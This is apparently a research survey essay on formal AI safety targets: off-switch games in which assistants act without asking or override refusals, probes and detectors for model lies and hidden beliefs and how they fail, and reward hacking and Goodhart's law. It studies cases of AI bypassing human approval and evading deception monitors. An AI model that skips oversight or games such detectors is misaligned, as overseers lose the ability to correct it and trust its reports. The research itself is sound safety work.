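The machine predicts that a refusal would stop it, and it currently judges the risk of losing a good outcome that way to be too high, so it acts without asking. An expected-utility maximiser with the same beliefs would have no reason to avoid asking, because it would go ahead whatever the answer.

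A machine's doubt about its own updating can have the same effect. Suppose the hotel assistant thinks there is a probability d that it will draw the opposite conclusion from whatever Alice tells it. Hearing her answer is then worth 40.5 − 41d, so the assistant will book without asking if d is above 1.2%.

Neth's other argument, which motivates the error rate, is that Alice's answers can be misleading. She may speak over a noisy line, lie, deceive herself about what she wants, or misstate her preferences for strategic reasons. A machine that takes this into account may still want to hear her answer without agreeing to be bound by it. At an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth 39.68, while hearing the answer and then choosing freely is worth 40, because the assistant books regardless of what she says. Designers could try to make the machine ignore the possibility of misleading answers, but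 Neth expects that its poor model of people would then make it too bad at tasks like negotiation for anyone to rely on it.

Neth accepts that overriding a human's probable mistake can be rational, and can look acceptable from outside if the machine's prior is reasonable. The machine still meets the formal target of maximising the human's utility while unsure what that utility is. The guarantee that it will let itself be switched off fails because the theorem assumes a human who never errs, which is a false model. This failure matters more when the action is irreversible. Neth uses Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. A machine that is confident in the plan and doubts that people will answer accurately could carry it out without asking.

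### A rational human who has not seen the code

Even a human who never makes a mistake may lack information that the machine has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) gives each player a private observation and otherwise changes little about the original game. The human and the machine have the same goal, asking the human carries no penalty, and the human is perfectly rational.

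In their main example, an assistant has to delete files on a user's computer. The operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the user knows which. The assistant has either legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth the following:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
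|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. On version 1.0, the average is (3 − 5)/2 = −1, so the user refuses. On version 2.0, the average is (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she approves. The average over all four cases is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

Suppose the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, the best the two can do. If the assistant also asked about legacy code, the user would still approve it on version 2.0, which changes nothing, but she would refuse it on version 1.0, which loses 3. The assistant therefore acts without asking a perfectly rational user half the time.

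Judged by the payoffs, the assistant is right, because the user does better on average than if the assistant always asked. The theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes the human knows everything the machine knows. Garber and colleagues still warn against treating such behaviour as harmless. A payoff function may leave out part of what people care about, so a policy that maximises it may not be what they want.

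They also show that the machine can always defer without loss if the human knows everything relevant that the machine knows, even if neither knows the whole situation. The machine never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that the human knows.

### When more information means less deference

These two extremes suggest that giving the human more information should make the machine defer more. Garber and colleagues give a counterexample with three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

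| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of the version number, she refuses to run the code on 1.0 and 1.1, where running it is bad on average, and approves it on 2.0. The assistant always asks, and the average payoff is 1. If she can see the full number, approving on 1.1 becomes worthwhile because code B works there. But if the assistant asked about code A, she would also approve it on 1.1, where it does harm, and refuse it on 1.0, where it helps. Asking about code A can therefore only lower the payoff, so the assistant runs it without asking. The average payoff rises to 4/3, and the assistant defers less.

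Giving the machine less information can also make it defer less often. In the appendix to the full version, Garber and colleagues describe a bug-fixing assistant that asks the programmer when there are few or some bugs and acts alone when there are many. If it can no longer tell "some" from "many", it asks only when there are few.

Communication seems a more natural remedy. In the file-deletion game, if the assistant can add one word, "legacy" or "modern", when it asks, the user makes the right decision in all four cases, the average rises to 2, and the assistant has no reason to bypass her. In general, a machine that can report everything it has observed can always defer, but a machine that can report only part of it may defer less than one that can report nothing.

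The table below adapts the example that Garber and colleagues use to prove this. The machine observes one of three cases, two of them rare, and the human is in one of four situations. Each entry is the probability-weighted contribution to the total payoff if the action goes ahead.

| | Rare case 1 | Rare case 2 | Common case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| Situation 2 | −10 | 5 | −1 |
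| Situation 3 | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
| Situation 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With no way to tell the cases apart, the machine always asks, and the human approves only in situation 4, for a total of 30. With two possible messages, the machine does best to use them for the two rare cases, which yields 15 from each, and to act alone in the common case, which yields 9.5. The total is 39.5, compared with at most 39 if it always asks. With three messages, it can identify every case and always asks again, for a total of 41.5. If each rare case has a probability of 1%, the machine asks 100% of the time with no messages, 2% with two and 100% with three. (The original has 1 where this table has 1.5. With 1, a machine that always asks and uses one message for two of the cases does equally well, so the example needs the small change.)

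These results depend partly on the human learning something from being asked. In the file-deletion game, a user who knows the assistant's policy can infer from a question that the code is modern. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who ignores this clue, and find that giving her more information can still make the machine defer less. It can even lower the payoff, which would give the machine a reason to keep her less informed.

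Yunjin Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a case in which serious harm results because a human operator would not treat a robot's question as a warning. A warehouse robot's sensors show that a shelf bracket is about to give way. Its planned grasp is worth −840 on average, compared with 430 if the shelf were sound. The operator cannot see the bracket and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, so she values the grasp at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would let it proceed even if the robot asked. Asking lowers the payoff by 100 and would change nothing, so the robot doesn't ask, and the stack falls. If the operator understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she would stop it, and the loss would be 100 instead of 840.

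Here the robot's failure to ask benefits no one. The failure also depends on the robot having only two options, to go ahead or to ask, whereas in the original off-switch game it could also switch itself off.

### Why an observer cannot tell

Suppose a user on version 1.0 sees her assistant run code without asking. If the assistant is sound, the code is legacy code and she gains 3. If it has confused the two types, the code is modern and her computer crashes. Both assistants skip the question equally often and would give the same explanation. She could tell them apart before the code runs only if she knew whether the code was legacy or modern, which she doesn't. Alice has the same difficulty when her assistant overrides a refusal, because it would make the same booking whether it soundly judged that she misspoke or relied on a badly chosen prior.

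Always asking is worth 1 whether the assistant is sound or confused, because the user's decision doesn't depend on how the assistant reads the code. Letting it skip the question is worth 1.75 if it is sound and −0.25 if it is confused. The user should allow this only if the chance of confusion is below 37.5%. If a crash were worth −50 instead of −5, a sound assistant would behave the same and still be worth 1.75, but the limit would fall to about 5.7%. This supports the advice of Milli and colleagues to err on the side of obedience, even though a sound machine would do better without it.

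A single run is weak evidence of whether the assistant is sound, since even a sound assistant fails when it runs legacy code on version 2.0, and a confused one succeeds when it runs modern code there. Over hundreds of deletions, the user could compare the average payoff with what she would get if the assistant always asked. She could not make this comparison for an action the machine takes only once, such as turning the sky orange.

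## Logical consistency as a test for what a language model believes

An assistant's behaviour may not reveal whether its reasoning is sound. Researchers can also examine a trained language model's *activations*, the numbers the network computes as it processes a text. If these contain a record of what the model takes to be true, people could compare that record with what the model writes and catch it lying.

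The usual tool is a *probe*, a small separate program that takes activations as input and outputs, for example, the probability that a statement is true. Researchers can train a probe on statements already labelled true or false, but that does not help with questions people cannot answer, where a false answer would be hardest to catch. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a way to train a probe without labels. The intended property was for the probe's output to match what the model takes to be true, whatever the model writes. The formal target was for the probe's probabilities for a statement and its negation to add up to one and not both be near a half.

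### Contrast-consistent search

The method, *contrast-consistent search*, turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". Call the probe's outputs for these texts p⁺ and p⁻. The probe is a weighted sum of the activations, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights to make this loss as small as possible on average:

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

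The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could make this loss zero by always outputting 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, requires at least one of the two to be near zero. The probe's answer is "Yes" if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above 0.5.

Here is the loss for one of the paper's example questions, "Is 22 + 59 = 237?", with four possible probes:

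| Probe | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks the truth | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | No |
| Tracks whether the question starts with "Is" | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | Yes |
| Always undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | None |
| Accepts both texts | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 | None |

The loss penalises the last two probes, as intended. But the second probe, which gets the sum wrong, has the same loss as the first.

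Burns and colleagues argued that truth has consistency properties that few other features of a language model are likely to share, though they knew that the loss did not define truth. They tested the method on six models and ten datasets. Excluding one model that had trained on most of the test datasets, the method's probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. They also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

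The probe seems to have the intended property of staying right when the model's output is wrong, but the prefix may have lowered the output's accuracy just by being unfamiliar. A footnote reports that correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models. The paper did not test the method on models that actively lie, because its authors knew of no suitable test.

### Why any yes-or-no feature passes

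Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the second row of the table is no accident. Take any rule h that assigns each question a 1 or a 0, and define a probe by p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The consistency loss is

(h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = (h − h)² = 0.

The confidence loss, min(h, 1 − h)², is also 0 because either h or 1 − h must be 0. The total loss is therefore the lowest possible, and the probe's answer to each question is h. The rule that sets h could be whether the question mentions an animal or has an even number of letters. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to answer ten questions, and for each one there is a probe with a perfect score.

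A probe that only detected an animal would fail the consistency test because it would give both texts the same output. A probe that combines the animal with the last word passes, because the last word differs between the two texts and reverses the probe's output.

A second theorem extends the result to imperfect probes. Suppose a probe outputs 0.1 and 0.8 for some question, and someone flips both outputs, to 0.9 and 0.2. The consistency loss is 0.01 either way. The confidence loss rises from 0.01 to 0.04, but only because the original formula measures closeness to 0 and not closeness to 1. Farquhar and colleagues corrected this asymmetry, so flipping no longer changes the loss. Flipping any probe's outputs on some of the questions can therefore produce any pattern of answers with the same loss. Flipping all of them reverses every answer. Burns and colleagues had handled that case by reporting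 whichever reading was more accurate, and they also described a way to choose between the two without labels.

The theorems show that these probes exist, but not that training finds them. A weighted sum of activations may be unable to express some of them, and training may reach some more easily than others. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the method finds truth in practice.

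### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues used Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5-11B, and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B with further training to follow instructions. In the main experiments, the probes had to classify film reviews as positive or negative from Chinchilla's activations. The team compared contrast-consistent search with two standard methods that don't use the consistency loss: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the activations vary most, and k-means, which sorts them into clusters. They trained 50 probes with each method, from different random starting points.

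PCA, k-means and contrast-consistent search all classified the reviews well with ordinary prompts. The team then added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. PCA, k-means and many of the probes from contrast-consistent search now separated the banana prompts from the shed prompts with 100% accuracy. Probes trained with labels still classified the reviews well, so the activations still contained the right answer.

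Before training, both papers subtract the average activation for each label from the activations of the texts with that label, so that a probe cannot simply detect the label. This step does not remove the combination of label and word. Half the texts in each group end in "Banana" and half in "Shed", so the combination averages out within the group. The correct answer survives the subtraction for the same reason.

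Real data rarely contain stray words like "banana", so the next experiment used a more natural distraction. The prompt described a character called Alice as an expert whom everybody copies, then gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's sentiment poorly. They may have found the beliefs of a simulated character instead of the correct answer, though Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" matched one earlier in the prompt.

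The random words affected T5-FLAN-XXL less, and its probes matched Alice's view only when she repeated it several times. In a subtler version, the prompt included no opinion on the question at hand but showed Alice deliberately misclassifying texts about companies. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes on Chinchilla then gave Alice's wrong answer for companies. PCA and k-means stayed accurate, and so did the probes on T5-FLAN-XXL.

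### Whether training favours the truth

A defender can reply that consistency was only a necessary condition, and that training may make truth so prominent inside a model that a search finds it first. Burns and colleagues had some evidence for this. Probes trained on one dataset often worked on quite different ones, and a method based on PCA reached 70.1% accuracy, close to that of their own method. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, later showed one way training could make truth prominent. In ordinary text, true statements tend to appear together, so telling true from false helps a model predict what comes next. Their one-layer toy model first memorised individual facts and then learned to separate true statements from false ones.

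The experiments support part of this reply. With ordinary prompts, the most prominent feature often was the correct answer. But in those cases the method succeeds because the answer is prominent, and the consistency test adds little. Farquhar and colleagues found that the predictions of PCA, which does not use the test, agreed with those of contrast-consistent search more often than the two methods' accuracies alone would explain. When they made something else more prominent, the probes usually predicted that instead. Even innocent changes to the prompt affected the results. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, accuracy improved when the prompt told the model to interpret each question literally. The method provides no way to tell which prompt is right. A researcher could check against known answers, but the method was meant for questions whose answers are not known.

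One of the method's inventors, Collin Burns, had also suggested that only a few features would pass the test, so people could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and each of those sets of beliefs would be about as consistent as the model's own. Further consistency rules would exclude the banana features but not these sets of beliefs. The argument about what is useful for a model to represent seems right to me, but it remains a conjecture because the Alice experiment has a simpler explanation.

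*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise on a newer model, Llama 3.1, with a wider range of methods. The model had to choose which of two solutions to a maths problem was correct. When the prompt included a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation lowered most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. On public statements from a fact-checking website, nearly every method tracked the speaker's political leaning better than the facts, even when the prompt contained a question about the facts.

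*Cluster-norm* proposed a fix that groups similar activations and normalises each group separately, so that a difference such as banana versus shed disappears before training. Canavan and colleagues tried it and found that it did not change their conclusions. They warn that failures of this kind would go unnoticed, because the people most likely to use such a method have no correct answers to check it against.

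### What researchers now ask of a probe

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out four requirements, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: it is mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs.
- *Coherence*: it gives consistent results for negations, combinations and rephrasings of a statement.
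- *Uniformity*: the same way of reading it works across different subjects.
- *Use*: the model relies on it when producing its output.

Contrast-consistent search targeted a narrow form of coherence. Herrmann and Levinstein consider coherence alone too weak, because a probe that tracks "most Westerners believe this" would be about as coherent as one that tracks "this is true". Accuracy alone is also too weak. Probes that Azaria and Mitchell trained with labels in 2023 were over 80% accurate on a dataset of common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

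Requiring that the model use a representation when it answers seems the best protection against mistaking a record of the last word, such as "banana", for a belief, since such a record should have little to do with how a model answers factual questions. Researchers can test for use by altering the activations along the supposed truth direction and checking whether the answers get worse. But Herrmann and Levinstein concede that no comprehensive test exists, because nobody knows in enough detail how a model turns beliefs into text.

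Most recent work trains probes with labels and then tests them on unfamiliar material. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) prioritizes this kind of transfer over accuracy on familiar data, citing the trouble with negations. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect probe scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes applied to a model's early layers were almost perfect on simple statements but scored about 0 on negated ones, meaning they ranked nearly every true statement below the false ones. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

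Transfer can also fail between kinds of lie. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama 3.3 70B transferred well among five types of truth but missed sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. The gap was wider in chat models than in their base models. This counts against the hope that training will favour truth, because some training appears to make one kind of falsehood harder to find.

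A stricter test uses cases in which truth and its rivals point in opposite directions. If a probe has only seen a model comply with its instructions, its designers cannot tell whether it tracks the truth or the answer that the instructions prescribe, according to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), and more data of the same kind will not settle the matter. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built three such tests:

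- *Likelihood*: earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the model is more likely to produce a false answer than a true one.
- *Persona belief*: the model plays a character who privately believes something false, for example that 7 × 6 = 13.
- *Compliance*: the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to rate "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, above "[11]".

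Eight earlier probes each failed at least one of the three tests. A new probe, trained on elementary facts and on answers that conflicted with instructions, passed all three. This is clear progress, but passing rules out only three alternative explanations of what the probe detects, and the theorem about contrast-consistent search shows that there can be many.

Von Klinski and colleagues had to decide whether a probe should track the character's beliefs or the default assistant's when a model plays a flat-earther. They chose the assistant's, meaning what the model consistently answers when it has no incentive to lie. They collected 8,916 responses from three models, some as the assistant and some as one of 15 characters with false beliefs. At first, a probe could succeed just by recognising a character's prompt, because only those prompts came with false answers. When the team placed true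 and false answers after the same prompt, many of the earlier probes failed.

### Where the labels come from

Testing a lie detector requires examples in which a model believes one thing and says another. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that the field lacks examples anyone can label with confidence. A model told to play a liar may only be role-playing. A prompt may also change what the model believes, in which case its false answer is honest. And a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may have learned a reflex, without trying to make Alice believe anything.

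*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* studies models that make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. Probes trained with labels could usually recover the correct answer from the models' middle layers. This is good evidence that those layers contained the information, but weaker evidence that a probe can detect a lie.

Researchers avoid this problem by using a working definition. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), which uses a dataset called Liars' Bench, counts a reply as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and answered incorrectly on a statement that it otherwise gets right. Anyone can check whether a reply meets this definition, but the definition relies on inferring what the model believes in one setting from its answer in another, and Smith and colleagues question that inference. The label has also become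 a formal target, and a probe can match it perfectly without detecting lies.

In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving at the UK's AI Security Institute tried to get better labels by training 13 models to hold a hidden belief that shows up in their written reasoning but not in their answers. One model reasons that the user is female and chooses feminine forms when translating into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. They tested four detectors. Three used activations or output probabilities, and the fourth was another model that read the written reasoning.

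Across 31 models, all four detectors did better with more capable models on lies induced by a prompt. On the 13 trained models, the median balanced accuracy of the first three detectors fell from between 0.81 and 0.85 to between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. The detector that read the models' reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the team had selected models whose reasoning revealed their lies. Cooney and colleagues point out that this circularity is hard to avoid. To prove that a model believes the opposite of what it says, researchers must already have detected the lie another way, so their tests leave out any lie that nobody can detect.

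They conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, but could still be useful as one auditing tool among several. A detector used for auditing only needs to respond to something that tends to accompany lying, but it must keep false alarms rare, and a high AUROC does not guarantee this. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the falsifying runs when the threshold was set to raise false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and only 18.9% when it was set to 1%. The probe could not have been reading the beliefs of the model that did the falsifying, because that model was Gemini and the probe read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed Gemini's transcripts.

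Some researchers have stopped looking for a single truth probe. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the design of the system prompt accounted for 70.6% of the variation in their performance, more than the training data or the choice of layer. It recommends matching each probe to a particular type of deception. This improves detection, but only if the people choosing the probe know in advance what type of deception to expect.

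## Whether these failures are cases of Goodhart's law

People often attribute failures like these to Goodhart's law. The diagnosis matters because, if optimisation broke a measure that used to work, optimising less should help. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term strictly, for cases where optimisation destroys a statistical relationship between an aim and its proxy, the measure that stands in for it. Under this definition, a target that never tracked its aim does not qualify.

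They distinguish four variants:

- *Regressional*: the proxy is the aim plus noise, so picking high scores also picks favourable noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone.
- *Extremal*: extreme scores occur in conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds its design limit.
- *Causal*: someone raises the proxy by a route that does not affect the aim. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes selecting chatbot answers for length, because informative answers tend to be long, and getting longer answers that are no better.
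- *Adversarial*: another agent with different goals exploits the proxy. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, the British paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the "adversarial" category is too broad to be very useful, and that the regressional variant does not seem to be what the original law was about. The first objection applies here because almost any capable agent that maximises a score its designer wrote down could count as adversarial. The label therefore explains little until someone identifies how the agent broke the relationship between the score and the intended safety property.

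### How well the cases fit

| Case | Closest variant | Where the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Arm that presses the button on tails | Causal | The agent stays indifferent to the press throughout |
| Machinery that ignores the button | None | Indifference never had any bearing on the machines |
| Rescued vase put back on the belt | Extremal | The agent hardly has to search |
| Subagent that escapes an impact penalty | Adversarial | Good fit |
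| Deference that shrinks with confidence | None | The machine maximises the real aim, not a proxy |
| Consistent probe that tracks "banana" | None | The test never favoured truth over other features |

The subagent is the clearest case of Goodhart's law. An agent's attainable utility tracks its power until the penalty gives the agent a reason to act through a subagent. This resembles the story in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them.

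The arm also fits fairly well, because building it is an intervention that makes the average over worlds without a press differ from the average over all worlds. In the vase example, deviation from the inaction baseline tracks damage among plans that either do harm or do nothing, but once the agent has done something useful, it measures the benefit. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a change in regime.

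The other three cases fail a simple test: whether weakening the optimiser reduces the problem. Weaker optimisation does help with Armstrong's subagent, because an agent that picked its actions half at random would almost never assemble it with exactly the right program. But a construction agent that chose between its two designs with equal probability would still build the runaway machines half the time. Of the 1,024 probes with a perfect score on ten questions, only one gives all the right answers, so searching less thoroughly among them would not help. In the off-switch game, weaker optimisation could even make the machine ignore a refusal that it would otherwise have respected.

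Consistency is only a necessary condition for being a record of the truth. Such a record should pass the consistency test, but many other things can pass it too. Utility indifference is arguably not even necessary for an agent to shut down on request, since an agent that valued obeying orders could do so without being indifferent to the shutdown button.

### What happens to whatever a proxy leaves out

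*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves results about objectives that omit something people value. Its model describes the world by a list of attributes. A person's utility rises with every attribute, but a shared resource limits how high the attributes can rise together. The robot's objective includes only some of them.

In their example, a platform's utility is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four values may add up to at most 100. Suppose that none can fall below 0 and that they start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a utility of 16. The designer tells the robot to maximise only revenue and engagement. The robot may pass through 5, 5, 5 and 5, where utility is 20, the highest possible. It then continues to about 7.07, 7.07, 0 and 0, where utility is about 14.1, less than at the start.

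The robot can lower any omitted attribute that is above its minimum to gain more of something it gets credit for. So if the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum.

That need not be a disaster, since the minimum may be tolerable. A second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. For every level of utility, the feasible states at least that good must form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, this means that going too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns and rising costs make the compactness condition likely, but the proof that they suffice also requires that the attributes contribute separately to utility and to resource use.

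This result explains the runaway machinery better than any of the four variants of Goodhart's law. The target omits the mechanism that halts the machines, so the agent can drop that mechanism without any earlier correlation breaking down. One could extend the term "Goodhart's law" to cover omissions, but the remedy would be different, because the designer has to add the missing attribute.

It explains less about the other cases. A probe that tracks "banana" does not use up any resource needed to track truth, and putting a vase back on a belt does not free resources for the task.

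Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The robot could hold every unmentioned attribute constant, or the person could keep updating the objective to cover whatever currently matters most. With regular updates, each step improves the outcome if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough between them. But both remedies assume that a problem from the earlier cases has been solved. The first requires the robot to do what impact penalties were supposed to achieve, and the second requires a robot that does not interfere with the updates, as the paper acknowledges.

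*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) reports that Wang and Huang later extended this result by proving that an agent optimising a limited set of evaluation signals must under-invest in any quality the signals omit. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports Neth's objection that the original model covers only proxies with missing attributes, whereas a proxy might include every attribute in simplified form.

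Their own model is closer to a research definition, because it separates passing a test from what happens afterwards. Researchers check that an agent's values meet some condition, then deploy the agent to optimise the world. In the simplest version, values run from 0 to 1, and the condition is that the agent and humans disagree on the value of at most a share β of all states. When humans consider no state perfect, a catastrophic set of values can pass if β allows disagreement about even one state.

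The example is a railway junction with two switches, which give four possible settings. Humans value these at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. The agent agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1, so it chooses the crash despite agreeing with humans on 75% of the settings. With ten switches there are 1,024 settings, and an agent could agree with humans on 99.9% of them and still choose a crash. If humans rate some states as perfect, the test can tolerate more errors.

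Like the theorem about consistent probes, this one is about what can pass, and it does not show that training would produce such an agent. It does show why a high rate of agreement is weak support for a definition if a strong optimiser will later search for the exceptions.

### When raising a proxy can never do harm

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy is safe to improve by any route. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

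J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ is the expected proxy reward and J₂ the expected true reward. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward, and the two are *unhackable*.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because leaving out the kitchen can produce ties but never ranks a less valuable set of rooms above a more valuable one.

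That safety disappears if the robot can randomise. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic with probability 0.9. The proxy reward is 0.9 and the true reward is 1.9. If it instead always cleans only the attic, the proxy rises to 1 and the true reward falls to 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. On any set of policies that contains an open set (all small variations on some policy), two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action. Outside those two cases, the weights differ in a way that lets some small change in policy raise one reward and lower the other.

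For a finite set of policies, a useful unhackable proxy is guaranteed to exist unless the visit counts of all the policies lie on a single line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found this exception, a small gap in the original theorem, and extended the impossibility result from rewards to world models. If an agent plans with a slightly wrong model, there are usually two policies that the model ranks in the wrong order. For world models, even a finite set of policies gives no general guarantee.

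The paper then asks how far ahead an agent can plan before a serious reversal becomes possible. Let δ be the largest gap between the model's predictions and the true probabilities, let ε be the largest reversal the designer will tolerate, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. The safe horizon is

H = ((1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)) / 2.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, H is 11 steps. Reducing δ a hundredfold, to 0.0001, extends H only to 101 steps. This is relevant to the cases caused by a false model, and designers can calculate H, though only for worlds with a finite number of states.

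Unhackability is the wrong guarantee for a pass-or-fail definition. We can score a system 1 if it meets the formal target and 0 if not, and score the intended property the same way. If the target is a necessary condition for the property, any system that fails the target also lacks the property, so moving from it to a system that meets the target can never lose the property. The pair of scores is therefore unhackable. But unhackability allows ties, and every system that meets the target gets the same target score, including systems that lack the property, such as the banana probes. The score therefore gives no reason to choose a system that has the property.

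The problem gets worse when designers optimise the *probability* of meeting the target. Half the runs of one training method might produce a safe system that meets the target, while the other half miss the target. Every run of another method might produce an unsafe system that meets it. The second method would score higher, 1 against 0.5, despite never producing a safe system.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) applies Skalse and colleagues' definition to a current training method, in which language models learn from an automatic checker's verdicts. The reward depends on how many answers the checker accepts, including wrong answers that exploit its errors, so the reward can rise while correctness falls. This would happen if accepted answers rose from 60% to 80% while correct ones fell from 58% to 50%.

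Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and note that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. The reversal may be tiny or involve policies that no training run would reach. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and hacking occurs if the policy that maximizes the proxy does worse than the reference policy on the true reward. This definition is closer to Goodhart's law in the strict sense because it requires a correlation that can break down, but it therefore excludes targets that never correlated with the aim.

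Other results concern how strongly a proxy can be optimised. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) treats the proxy as the aim plus an error. If both follow bell curves and the aim varies more than the error, selecting for ever higher scores keeps raising the aim, even though its correlation with the proxy approaches zero. For example, if the aim has a variance of 2, the error has a variance of 1 and the two are uncorrelated, selecting scores above a high threshold gives an average aim of about two-thirds of that threshold. In another example, the error produces far more extreme values than the aim does, and the largest errors tend to occur with the smallest values of the aim. The aim then falls towards its minimum as the threshold rises. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) had already shown that the likelihood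 of extreme errors determines whether over-optimising is merely useless or harmful.

If there is a best amount of optimisation, a designer could try to stop there. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for certain ways of selecting a model's answers, the true reward either moves in one direction as optimisation increases or reverses direction exactly once. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless its proxy contains an enormous amount of information about the true reward. It also proves that a much simpler proxy can still do good if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

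These results are hard to apply to a research definition because they treat the error as having a known distribution, and nobody knows the distribution of clever subagents.

### Do researchers keep definitions because they can prove things about them?

If researchers do favour definitions that yield theorems, that is a regressional effect, with provability as the noise.

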